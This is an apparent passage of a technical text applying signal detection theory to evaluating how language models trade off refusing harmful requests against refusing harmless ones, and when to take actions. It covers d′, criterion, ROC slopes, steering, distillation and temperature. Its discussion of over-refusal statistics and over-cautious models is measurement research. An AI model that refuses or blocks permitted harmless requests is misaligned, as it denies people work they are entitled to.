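This is the sensitivity. The criterion is usually measured from the midpoint between the two averages, which gives

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

(This c is unrelated to coverage, which has the same symbol.) A positive c indicates a bias against refusing, and a negative c indicates a bias toward it. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives these formulas and their equivalents for other kinds of task.

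### The model that misses more can have the better curve

Applied to the two models, the formulas give:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 30% | 1.64 | −0.52 | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Model B | 85% | 5% | 1.04 | −1.64 | 2.68 | 0.30 |

B separates harmful from harmless requests better than A, and it misses more harmful requests only because its criterion is stricter. If B's operator relaxed the criterion until B refused 30% of harmless requests, as A does, z(H) would be 2.68 − 0.52 = 2.16, a hit rate of about 98% against A's 95%. If A's operator tightened its criterion to match B's false-alarm rate of 5%, A would refuse only 70% of harmful requests against B's 85%. Equal-variance curves with different d′ never cross between the corners, so B would be better at every false-alarm rate.

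*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses this method to compare refusals across 13 models. Each model's curve comes from a single number, its d′ averaged over up to nine system-prompt settings, and equal variances are assumed for every model. The separate points from those settings could have been used to check that assumption, but only if changing the prompt didn't move the model's curve.

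### Unequal variances can reverse the ranking

There is no particular reason for the two distributions to be equally wide. Harmful requests might vary more than harmless ones, from blatant demands to carefully disguised ones. Suppose that the harmless distribution has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful one has an average of m and a standard deviation of σ. Then z(FA) is still −x, but z(H) is (m − x)/σ. Eliminating x gives

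z(H) = a + s·z(FA), with a = m/σ and s = 1/σ.

On axes marked in z units, the ROC curve is therefore a straight line with slope s. The slope is 1 when the variances are equal and lower when the harmful distribution is wider.

One point can't determine the slope, because lines of every slope pass through it. If B's slope were 0.52, its intercept a would be 1.04 + 0.52 × 1.64, or 1.89. Its predicted z(H) at A's false-alarm rate would be 1.89 − 0.52 × 0.52, or 1.62, a hit rate of about 94.7%. That is below A's 95%, so changing only the assumed slope reverses the ranking at that false-alarm rate.

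The reversal is tiny and requires a slope below about 0.54. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 on factual questions, and most of that range would leave B ahead. At 0.84, B's predicted hit rate is 97.6%. But slopes for factual confidence may not apply to refusals. An evaluator who has only these two points can conclude that B probably has the better curve at A's false-alarm rate if the variances are fairly similar. Otherwise, the two points aren't enough to tell which curve is better there.

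With a slope below 1, d′ also changes as a model moves along its own curve. At the slope of 0.52, B would have a d′ of 2.68 at its current setting but only 2.14 if its operator relaxed the criterion to a false-alarm rate of 30%. Someone who computed d′ before and after would think B had become worse at recognising harm, when only its readiness to refuse had changed. At any slope below 1, the error favours the stricter setting, which in this example is B's.

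If the slope is known, there is a measure that stays constant along the curve:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(FA)].

Cacioli prints the formula with s multiplying z(H) instead of z(FA), which is correct only if s stands for the inverse ratio. If both models had a slope of 0.52, d_a would be 2.41 for A and 2.37 for B. *Stop using d′ and start using da* (Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein) recommends d_a for research on human memory, where slopes are typically about 0.8. However, d_a can't be calculated from a single point alone, because the slope has to come from somewhere else.

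Testing more requests reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the error from assuming the wrong slope. Sampling error is substantial here, since with 200 requests of each kind, the gap of 0.51 between the two models' d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. But Verde, Macmillan and Rotello (2006) found in a study of single-point measures that unequal variances cause a bias that larger samples do not reduce. A larger sample would therefore make an evaluator more confident in a difference that might come from the wrong slope.

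Measures whose formulas contain no normal distribution also require assumptions. A′, a popular alternative to d′, estimates the area under the curve from triangles drawn around the one observed point. It gives 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B, which agrees with d′. Its companion measure of bias, B″, follows from a particular detection-theory model, but *Triangles in ROC Space* (1996) reports that many researchers choose A′ and B″ because they believe these measures make no assumptions about distributions.

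### What a second point adds

A single point sets a lower bound on the rest of the curve without any assumption about its shape. B's operator could keep all its present refusals and also refuse a random 26% of the remaining requests, which would raise its false-alarm rate to 30% and its hit rate to about 89%. B's best hit rate at that false-alarm rate is therefore between 89% and 100%, and A's 95% is in the middle of that range. If A had refused only 88% of harmful requests, B would have been better at a 30% false-alarm rate whatever the shape of its curve.

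A second setting of the same model narrows the range and gives an estimate of the slope:

s = [z(H₂) − z(H₁)] / [z(FA₂) − z(FA₁)].

Suppose B, at a more cautious setting, refuses 20% of harmless requests. If it refuses 92% of harmful ones, the slope is 0.46 and B's predicted hit rate at A's false-alarm rate is about 94%, just below A's. If it refuses 97%, the slope is 1.05 and the prediction is almost 99%. The second point therefore has to be fairly precise. With 100 harmful requests, an observed 92% is compatible with a true rate from about 85% to 96%, a range too wide to show which model would have the higher hit rate at A's false-alarm rate.

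A straight line fits any two points, so a third is needed to test whether a line is the right shape. The points must also all come from the same curve, but a new instruction may change how well the model distinguishes the cases as well as how readily it refuses. If the evaluator can choose the second setting, the best one brings B's false-alarm rate close to A's 30%. The two hit rates can then be compared directly, and the comparison depends very little on the slope.

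### Both estimates depend on the test items

Both d′ and c depend heavily on which harmful and harmless requests a test contains, but not on the proportion of each, because each rate is a share of its own kind. For example, suppose that a model refuses whenever its evidence exceeds 1.5, that harmful requests average 3, and that the test's harmless requests are obviously harmless and average 0. The model's hit rate is 93%, its false-alarm rate is 7%, its d′ is 3 and its c is 0. If borderline harmless requests that average 1 replace the obvious ones, the false-alarm rate rises to 31%, d′ falls to 2 and c falls to −0.5. The model then seems less discriminating and more inclined to refuse, although it hasn't changed.

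The criterion moved in this example because its zero point is the midpoint between the two averages, and the new requests shifted that midpoint. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude that criteria from different benchmarks are not comparable when the benchmarks have only yes-or-no labels. Their own test, FlipAct, instead uses a fixed rule to compute how strong the evidence is for each question. Comparing A with B avoids this problem only if both models faced the same requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested their ten open-weight models on 850 requests from two benchmarks, but because of cost they tested the three commercial models on samples of only 28 to 30 requests from one of the two. They therefore also report comparisons on matched requests.

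The choice of items can also affect the slope, as the counts from the GPT-4 primality test illustrate. As noted earlier, one curve could account for the points from both the March 2023 and June versions, despite an apparent large drop in sensitivity. With "prime" as the response, the formulas give a d′ of 2.52 for March and 0.90 for June. In z units, the single curve would be a line with a slope of 1.69. A slope above 1 means that the composites' scores were more widely spread than the primes', which is plausible for a test that mixed easy composites with hard ones, though two points can't confirm it.

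### Rates of 0% or 100%

If a model refuses every harmful request in a test, z(H) is infinite and so is d′. d′ is also infinite if the model refuses no harmless requests. Both results are common with good models and short tests, so evaluators need a correction. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (harmful requests refused and answered, harmless requests refused and answered), which makes the hit rate (hits + 0.5)/(n + 1) for n harmful requests. Another rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2n) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2n). In simulations, the log-linear rule was less biased and always underestimated d′, while the other rule could overestimate or underestimate it.

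Either rule makes the result depend on the length of the test. A model that sorts 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests perfectly has a d′ of 3.7 under the log-linear rule. With 400 of each, a perfect result gives 6.0. A perfect result sets only a lower limit on sensitivity, and a longer test sets a higher one, so neither number estimates the model's actual sensitivity. Ranking models with near-perfect results by d′ may therefore amount to ranking them by sample size.

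### Radiologists who differ in skill and in readiness

Economists have faced the same problem with doctors. Radiologists differ in how often they diagnose pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and researchers had usually attributed such differences to preferences, meaning that some doctors are more willing than others to make a diagnosis. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, also allowed for differences in skill. They studied radiologists in the US veterans' health system, where patients were assigned nearly at random, so each radiologist saw a similar mix of patients, much as each model in a good comparison receives the same requests.

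Missed cases were found when patients whom a radiologist had cleared turned out to have pneumonia soon afterwards. False alarms were harder to observe and had to be inferred. Let S be the share of all patients who have pneumonia, P the share a radiologist diagnoses with it, and M the share who have it but go undiagnosed. Correct diagnoses are then S − M of all patients, and false alarms are P − S + M. Random assignment makes this inference possible because it makes S the same for every radiologist. But S is not observed directly, so the data narrow down each radiologist's rates of correct diagnoses and false alarms without determining them exactly.

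Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases. If all radiologists had the same curve and differed only in their readiness to diagnose, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer. The finding is therefore strong evidence of differences in skill, and it doesn't depend on the exact shape of anyone's curve. Estimating the size of those differences does require a model that assumes a shape. In Chan and colleagues' model, diagnostic decisions would vary 39% less if all radiologists were equally skilled.

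The other 61% is not a clean measure of preferences, because skill affects how ready a radiologist ought to be. The estimated model implies that radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, and that the less skilled ones sensibly compensate by diagnosing more readily. The equal-variance formulas show why. With C_FP and C_FN as before, and π for the share of cases that call for a response, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

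c = (1/d′) × ln[C_FP(1 − π) / (C_FN π)].

Suppose that half of all requests are harmful and that missing a harmful request is ten times worse than refusing a harmless one. A model with a d′ of 3 should then refuse 23% of harmless requests, while a model with a d′ of 1 should refuse 96% of them. The second model's developer could have the same priorities as the first's and a worse classifier, even though the higher refusal rate may look like less concern about needless refusals. Requiring both models to refuse harmless requests at the same rate would make the weaker one miss far more harmful requests. Chan and colleagues similarly find that policies to improve radiologists' skill do better than imposing uniform guidelines on their decisions.

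### Summary curves from many diagnostic studies

Medical researchers face a related problem when they combine studies of one diagnostic test. Each study usually contributes a single hit rate, which medicine calls sensitivity, and a single specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. The studies often use different thresholds, and averaging each rate separately then makes the test look worse than it is. On an equal-variance curve with a d′ of 2, for example, one threshold gives a hit rate of 50% with 2% false alarms, and another gives 98% with 50%. The averages are 74% and 26%, but the test's actual hit rate at 26% false alarms is 91%.

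A summary ROC curve avoids this by treating the studies as points along a common curve. The early method of Moses and Littenberg works with logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], which plays much the same part as z. For each study, the analyst computes

D = logit(H) − logit(FA) and S = logit(H) + logit(FA),

and then fits a straight line that predicts D from S. D measures accuracy, as d′ does, and S measures readiness to give a positive result, as −2c does. If the fitted line is flat, accuracy doesn't depend on the threshold. According to *Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews*, reviewers adopted the method widely because it was easy to use, but later moved to hierarchical models that also account for chance variation within studies and unexplained differences between them. One of these models has separate parameters for readiness, accuracy and the shape of the curve, with readiness and accuracy varying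 from study to study. Another, the bivariate model, describes the joint distribution of the two rates.

A worked example in *Meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies in mental health* combines 30 studies of the MDQ, a screening questionnaire for bipolar disorder. At the studies' median false-alarm rate of 23%, the estimated hit rate is 70%, with a confidence interval from 64% to 77%. The curve covers only the false-alarm rates observed in the studies, from 0% to 53%, to avoid extrapolating.

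For AI models, these methods suit cases where several evaluators have tested one model at different settings. Pooling one point from each of ten models is riskier. Even if the points fall on a smooth arc, changing a model's settings may not move it along that arc, because each model may have its own curve that crosses the arc at a single point.

Steinhauser, Schumacher and Rücker (2016), in *Modelling multiple thresholds in meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy studies*, point out that even for a single diagnostic test, one pair of rates per study does not determine the summary curve, because analysts can draw the line through such points in many ways. The curve may also overstate the test's accuracy, because studies tend to report the threshold that worked best. Many studies publish results at several thresholds, but the standard models use only one.

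Steinhauser and colleagues use all of these results to estimate the two underlying distributions. At a threshold x, the share of healthy patients with a negative result is one point on the cumulative distribution of healthy patients' scores, and the share of ill patients with a negative result is one point on the other distribution. If both distributions are normal, then

z(specificity) = (x − μ₀)/σ₀ and z(1 − hit rate) = (x − μ₁)/σ₁,

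where μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation for healthy patients, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those for ill ones. Both equations are straight lines in x, so results at two thresholds are enough to draw them, and σ₀/σ₁ is the slope that a single point leaves unknown. The researchers fit the lines across all studies at once, allowing each study to deviate from the average. In their simulations, versions that let the two standard deviations differ performed better than versions that forced them to be equal. Since the method keeps track of the threshold itself, it also estimates the rates at any given threshold and finds the best one for a chosen weighting of the two errors, neither of which is possible from the pairs of rates alone.

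## Moving a model with instructions, internal steering and sampling settings

To get a second operating point from a model, an evaluator has to change something about how the model runs, such as the instructions in its prompt, the activations inside the network, or the way the software samples words. With all of these fixed, the model has one ROC curve, which an evaluator would trace by varying a threshold on its scores. A new setting may move the operating point along that curve, or it may give the model a different ROC curve. Either way, the model can reach the resulting pair of error rates, so the pair counts towards its tradeoff curve. But only a setting that keeps the model on one ROC curve lets an evaluator match its false-alarm rate to another model's without changing how well it tells the cases apart.

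### Instructions about priorities

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message) and combined each with the same user requests. The prompts belong to eight families with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking for clarification or offering a safe alternative. Each family has three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. In the refusal family, for example, a vague prompt tells the model to put safety first, an explicit one describes what to refuse, and the clearest adds instructions for uncertain cases.

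The researchers calculated d′ and c for every combination of model, family and clarity level, which gave 312 pairs of values for 13 models. They then used partial eta squared to measure how much of the variation in d′ and in c was associated with each factor. Partial eta squared is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains, so the values in a column need not add up to 1.

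| Factor | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

Prompts affected readiness to refuse much more than discrimination (d′). The average criterion (c) was 0.302 under the refusal family of prompts and 0.553 under the direct-answer family, and all 13 models were readier to refuse under the refusal prompts. At the average d′ of about 2.37, switching from direct-answer to refusal prompts would raise the hit rate from 74% to 81% and the false-alarm rate from 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also made models readier to refuse, with c falling from 0.506 to 0.435 and then 0.363, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The choice of model affected both measures far more than the choice of prompt did.

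These results don't establish that changing the prompt leaves any particular model's ROC curve unchanged. In the analysis, only effects shared across models count as effects of prompt family. If a prompt improved discrimination in one model and reduced it in another, the two effects would cancel out and count as unexplained variation. Gupta and Tanwisuth report that the direction of the differences in d′ between families did vary from model to model. The safer conclusion is that no prompt family reliably improved discrimination across models. Using prompts to adjust one model's operating point still requires testing that model.

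The data on the three commercial models are limited. Only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models shared were harmful. But the main pattern also holds for the ten open-weight models alone, where prompt family had a partial eta squared of 0.063 for sensitivity and 0.360 for the criterion.

The labels are a more serious concern. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified each response without seeing the request. A human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 responses from the commercial models, and most of the disagreements involved the category "safe help". This category includes refusals that offer a concrete safe alternative, and the calculation of d′ and c counts them as non-refusals. A model that turns down a harmful request and suggests something safer therefore scores a miss. Clarifying questions also count as non-refusals, which may explain some of the lower d′ under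 the clarification family (2.28, against 2.46 for direct answers).

A cautious instruction can also reduce sensitivity. Cacioli tried liberal and conservative system prompts on factual questions and found no graded shift in the criterion. The conservative prompt made two models decline 8% to 11% of questions. It moved the criterion by at most 0.11 and lowered d_a, the version of d′ that allows for unequal variances, by 0.11 to 0.25. Using that prompt to adjust the criterion would have done more harm than good, because it changed sensitivity more than it changed the criterion.

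### Telling the model how common the cases are

Another kind of instruction states how often each kind of case occurs. An ideal observer who learns that 80% of texts are AI-written, instead of 20%, should raise the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

A uniform shift leaves the order of the texts unchanged, so it moves the operating point along a single ROC curve.

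Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants, judged whether a human or an AI had written each text. A sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts. Laubrock calculated sensitivity from the AUROC of the log-odds, as d′ = √2 × z(AUROC), so the estimate did not depend on the threshold a model used to choose between its two answers.

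Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion could hardly move. Laubrock called a condition saturated if at least 98% of the texts got the same answer. Only 14 comparisons had no saturated condition. The criterion moved reliably in all 14, while d′ changed reliably in three, and the average change in d′ was 0.10.

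That is good evidence that a stated base rate acts mainly on the criterion, but the evidence is less clear-cut than the 14 comparisons suggest. Saturated answers can hide a shift in the criterion, but d′ can still be estimated fairly here because it came from the graded log-odds. Across all 72 comparisons, d′ changed reliably in 28, with an average change of 0.14 and no consistent direction. Many of the models also judged these texts at or below chance, so the study provides little evidence about how a stated base rate would affect a model that discriminates well.

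The size of the shift was hard to predict. Base models moved by only 0.18 to 1.40 on the log-odds scale, and each moved by nearly the same amount for every text. Five of the six post-trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93, well beyond the ideal 2.77, and their shifts differed considerably between texts. Uneven shifts can reorder the texts and so change the ROC curve. The shift also depended on wording. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, naming the human share before the AI share reduced it from 10.65 to 5.61. An operator can use a stated base rate to push a model in a chosen direction, but has to measure how far it moves. The same is true of prompts that state how serious each type of error is, as in the triage case in the next section.

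Prompts can change discrimination when they add information about the task. Laubrock also placed labelled examples before each text. Two examples hardly helped, but 16 raised d′ reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chat messages and in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. The examples showed the models which features were associated with human or AI authorship in that material. An evaluator who adds examples to a prompt to make a model more cautious may therefore also improve its ROC curve.

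### Steering the activations

Internal steering avoids the prompt altogether. While a language model processes text, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. To steer a model towards "yes", a researcher first records the activations at one layer when the model answers yes and when it answers no. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, w. (A probe trained to predict the model's answer gives a similar one.) During later runs, the researcher adds a multiple of that direction to the activations h at that layer:

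h → h + λw.

λ sets the strength of the steering. Steering would shift every case by the same amount, exactly as moving a threshold does, if the final answer depended only on how far the activations lay along w. But the later layers use the activations in more complex ways, and a large λ can disrupt those layers, so only experiments can show whether steering preserves discrimination.

### FlipAct's evidence scale

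Dong and colleagues developed FlipAct to measure sensitivity and criterion for one decision, namely whether an action is warranted. Each question describes an object in some state, names a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. The state is an integer v, with 0 as normal. A tool moves the state in a direction δ (+1 or −1) by a magnitude μ of one to three steps. The evidence for using it is the distance by which it brings the state closer to normal:

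ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|.

The correct answer is yes if ΔU is above zero. Crossing two tools with two states gives four questions that require the same knowledge but have different answers:

| | Humidifier (adds 2 steps of moisture) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (v = −2) | 2 − 0 = +2, yes | 2 − 5 = −3, no |
| Dangerously wet room (v = +3) | 3 − 5 = −2, no | 3 − 0 = +3, yes |

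The main set has 1,880 questions, and the answer to half of them is yes. Language models estimated each tool's properties, but the rule computed every answer. When a model from outside the project repeated the estimates, its magnitudes matched the originals for about two thirds of the tools and never differed by more than one step. Simulated errors at that rate barely changed the ranking of the models.

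For each tested model, Dong and colleagues fitted the curve

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(ΔU − τ)]).

The slope a measures sensitivity, since a steep curve means the answers depend strongly on the evidence. The crossing point τ is the criterion, the amount of evidence at which half of the model's answers are yes. A positive τ means reaching that point takes more evidence than the rule requires. The rule sets zero on this scale, so τ, unlike c, doesn't depend on the midpoint of the cases in the test.

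### What FlipAct found in 44 models

The researchers tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity (a) usually rose with size within a family. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, for example, it was 0.34 at 4 billion parameters and 0.58 at 32 billion. The models' a values also predicted d′ on three of four other tests of when to act, with correlations from 0.67 to 0.70, but not on the fourth (0.02). These three correlations make it more plausible that a measures a general ability to recognise when to act.

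The criterion followed size less closely. Two releases of Mistral Small both had 24 billion parameters, but τ was +2.18 for the January 2025 release and −1.10 for the June 2025 release. The published accuracies imply that the January release answered yes to about 44% of warranted actions and 22% of unwarranted ones, while the June release answered yes to about 76% and 48%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6 for the January release and 0.8 for the June release, so the two differed much more in how readily they answered yes than in how well they distinguished warranted actions from unwarranted ones. Someone who looked only at warranted actions would think the June release was far more capable.

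The exact values of τ are less reliable than their signs. Models responded to whether an action helped or harmed, but hardly to how much. At every magnitude, the median share of yes answers was 13% to 17% for harmful actions and 43% to 52% for helpful ones. When models answered without step-by-step reasoning, the researchers could estimate the criterion well for 21 of them. In 9 of those 21, the observed share of yes answers never reached one half, so τ depends on where the fitted curve crosses that level. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret τ only by its sign and rank.

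A positive τ can also reflect a bias toward answering "no". To separate this bias from caution about acting, the researchers also asked the reverse question, for instance whether using the tool would be a mistake. If τ_d is the model's real threshold for acting and b is its bias toward "no", the original question gives τ_d + b and the reversed one gives τ_d − b, so the average of the two is τ_d and half their difference is b. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered no to both versions. Their b was between 3 and 4 and their τ_d was within one unit of zero, so an evaluator who used only the original question could mistake their bias for reluctance to act. The other 12 models remained conservative after the correction.

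### Moving the criterion by steering and by training

The researchers steered five models towards acting and tested them on 600 examples from When2Call, a benchmark of whether a model uses a software tool when it should. The criterion, c, fell for all five, as intended. It fell most for Mistral Small, from 0.39 to −0.13, and that model called the tool in 55% of cases instead of 37%. For the other four, c fell by 0.03 to 0.19. No model's accuracy changed by more than four percentage points.

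Two details weaken this result. For each model, the researchers chose the steering strength that moved the criterion furthest while keeping d′ within 25% of its original value, so the selection prevented large changes in sensitivity. Steering also worked less well when they extended the test to 16 models. Eleven moved significantly towards acting, but only four of those also passed both control tests, which included comparisons with random directions of the same length.

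Dong and colleagues then made the shift permanent in four models by training each one to reproduce the answer probabilities of its own steered copy, a form of distillation. For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct answers. They measured all results on questions kept out of training.

| Model | Original | After distillation from the steered copy | After training on correct answers |
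|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | a 0.47, τ +2.33, 60% correct | a 0.55, τ −2.11, 64% | a 1.09, τ −0.02, 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | a 0.75, τ +1.88, 65% | a 0.73, τ +0.86, 70% | a 1.22, τ +0.18, 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | a 0.36, τ +2.17, 59% | a 0.35, τ +0.30, 61% | a 1.56, τ −0.41, 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | a 0.59, τ +3.47, 59% | a 0.42, τ +0.19, 62% | a 1.16, τ +0.08, 79% |

Distillation shifted the criterion substantially but raised accuracy only slightly. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity and accuracy much more, although those gains did not carry over to other benchmarks. The contrast shows that a better criterion can add only a little accuracy when a model discriminates poorly.

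No model's sensitivity changed significantly after distillation, but that is weak evidence that it stayed the same. Mistral Small's slope fell by 0.17, with a standard error of 0.10, so a substantial loss is possible. An equivalence test limited the change to 0.12 in either direction for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, but was inconclusive for the other two models. The evidence is stronger on the five other benchmarks that allowed a graded score, where every distilled model's AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

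### A shift carries over but a level may not

The distilled models also became readier to act on six benchmarks outside FlipAct, with the criterion moving in that direction in all 23 pairings of model and benchmark that the researchers scored. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of case) rose by up to six points where a model had been too cautious. It mostly fell by up to four points or showed no clear change where a model had been too ready to act. Mistral Small lost about ten points on one benchmark because it already acted in nearly every case that called for it, so the shift could add little except false alarms.

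Part of what carried over was a preference for "yes". The researchers also distilled Qwen3-8B and Gemma from copies whose only change was a higher score for the word "Yes". On benchmarks with yes-or-no answers, these versions moved at least as far as the ones distilled from steered copies. On two benchmarks without such answers they moved less, though Qwen3-8B still moved half to three quarters as far, so steering changed more than the preferred word. Raising a word's score is simpler than steering, and may be enough for an operator whose model gives one-word answers. When Dong and colleagues tuned both methods on 50 labelled examples, adding a constant to the answer word's score did as well as steering in 19 of 20 pairings.

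Shifts carried over between benchmarks, but the models' original levels did not do so consistently. Across 18 models, the correlation between τ on FlipAct and c on another benchmark was −0.01 for When2Call, −0.02 for QuestBench and 0.19 for When2Tool. It was 0.51 for BFCL, but only 0.21 without the three models with the lowest τ. These correlations compare models on the same items, so differences between the benchmarks' items can't explain them. With only 18 models, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.47 and 0.47. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that a model that is cautious on one benchmark will be cautious on another, and a correction tuned on one may have the wrong sign for another.

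### Temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a score z. The sampling temperature T controls how strongly the choice favours the highest scores:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

At a low temperature, the software nearly always picks the top token, while a high temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance.

Temperature sweeps overturned earlier comparisons made at single settings. In the late 2010s, several research groups reported that text generators trained as generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a second network learns to spot generated text, wrote better sentences than generators trained to predict the next word. Caccia and colleagues, in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), varied the temperature and plotted quality against diversity, and found that the next-word generators had the better tradeoff. The GANs had looked better because the earlier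 comparisons measured quality alone, which a generator can improve by repeating a few safe patterns at the expense of diversity.

Temperature suited that purpose because it trades quality against diversity fairly directly. Cacioli tested whether it also works as a dial for factual answers, leaving sensitivity alone and moving only the criterion. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 answers. The evidence was the average log-probability of each answer's tokens, and sensitivity was how well it separated correct answers from wrong ones. On the TriviaQA questions, the results included:

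| Model | Temperature | AUROC | Criterion (c) | Slope in z units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 73.8% | −2.85 | 0.52 |
| | 1.0 | 77.3% | −2.40 | 0.63 |
| | 2.0 | 80.9% | −2.07 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1 | 62.0% | −2.88 | 0.56 |
| | 1.0 | 71.3% | −2.69 | 0.57 |
| | 2.0 | 76.4% | −2.56 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.1 | 75.1% | −2.51 | 0.77 |
| | 1.0 | 83.6% | −1.92 | 0.78 |
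| | 2.0 | 85.7% | −1.43 | 0.79 |

The criterion moved as Cacioli had predicted, but the AUROC also rose, by 7 to 15 percentage points between the lowest and highest temperatures. The base model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6% over the same range, so the higher AUROC did not come from greater knowledge. Cacioli attributes it to a wider spread of log-probabilities, which separated correct answers from wrong ones more clearly. Part of the cause is probably that high temperatures add wrong answers made of improbable tokens, which are easy to recognise as wrong. Adding obviously harmless requests to a refusal test has a similar effect, but here the temperature setting itself changes the test items.

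The shape of the ROC curve also changed. For both Llama models, the slope on TriviaQA rose with temperature, so a line through points from several temperatures would mix several ROC curves. Every slope was below 1, which means log-probabilities varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones. These effects may differ in size in larger models. In a human spot-check, Cacioli's automatic scoring had marked about 30% of correct answers wrong.

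In a yes-or-no decision, raising the temperature adds noise without moving the threshold. If a model's log-odds of refusing are L, it refuses with probability 1/(1 + exp(−L/T)), where T is the temperature. Suppose L is 2 for every harmful request and −2 for every harmless one. At a temperature of 0.5, the model refuses 98% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. At a temperature of 2, the figures are 73% and 27%. Both error rates rise, so the operating point moves towards the diagonal that represents random guessing. Raising the temperature is therefore a poor way to reduce refusals.

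Some noise can still help an evaluator. If L is 3 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, the model refuses everything near temperature zero, so its operating point is in a corner. At a temperature of 1, it refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 73% of the harmless ones, so the evaluator can see that it distinguishes between them.

### Longer reasoning and repeated samples

Written reasoning before an answer can improve discrimination, as it did for GPT-4 on senators and flights. On FlipAct, Dong and colleagues found this improvement only in small models. Switching reasoning on significantly raised the slope in four models with no more than four billion parameters, but in none of the six larger ones. The largest rise was in Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.04 to 0.42. In three of the larger models, reasoning mainly made the model more likely to act. For Qwen3.5-27B, τ fell from 2.67 to 1.57 while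 the slope barely changed.

In one example, Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning approved of using a hotplate on both very cold and very hot food. With reasoning, it rejected using one on the hot food. In another, Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning rejected a rivet gun both for an over-tightened joint and for a joint that was coming apart. With reasoning, it still rejected the first use but approved the second. However, FlipAct's questions need only one inference, and larger models might gain discrimination from reasoning on harder questions. The comparison also covers only reasoning on and off, not the range between low and high effort.

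Taking a vote over several samples can change the ROC curve and let the developer choose a point on it. Suppose a model refuses each harmful request with 80% probability per sample and each harmless one with 30% probability. If the developer draws five samples and refuses when at least three are refusals, the refusal rates become 94% for harmful requests and 16% for harmless ones, so both error rates fall. Changing the number of refusals required moves the operating point along the new curve. Requiring only one gives refusal rates of nearly 100% and 83%, and requiring all five gives 33% and 0.2%.

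That gain depends on the errors being random from one sample to the next. If the model always refuses the same 80 of 100 harmful requests and never refuses the other 20, voting changes nothing. FlipAct is close to this case. Dong and colleagues ran nine models twice with different random seeds, and each model gave the same answer both times on 93% to 100% of questions, so a vote could change at most about 7% of its answers. None of the 44 models got more than 69% right as released, so most of their errors would remain. Repeated sampling is more likely to help when a model writes out long working that can go wrong at different points, but each extra sample requires another run.

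### Checking a sweep

Before assuming that any of these settings only moves the operating point, an evaluator should check that sensitivity stays constant as the setting changes. Plain d′ can vary along a single ROC curve, so the AUROC of graded scores is a safer measure, as is d_a if the slope is known and stable. The evaluator should decide in advance how large a change in sensitivity would matter, then test whether the data rule out a change of that size. As with thresholds, this test should use different cases from those used to choose the settings.

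If sensitivity changes, a single line fitted through the points would be misleading, but the evaluator can still compare the points directly and keep the best ones.

Saturated results can make a constant sensitivity look variable. Suppose a model refuses all 100 harmful requests both before and after a prompt change, but its refusals of 100 harmless requests rise from 50 to 90. With the log-linear correction, d′ falls from 2.58 to 1.32, because the observed refusal rate on harmful requests can't rise any further. The true rate might have risen from 99.5% to 99.99%, which would mean almost no loss of sensitivity, but 100 requests are too few to detect the difference. Experiments inside the network have the same problem. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that copying activations from one run into another produced effects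 with erratic signs when the measured outcome was already at its ceiling.

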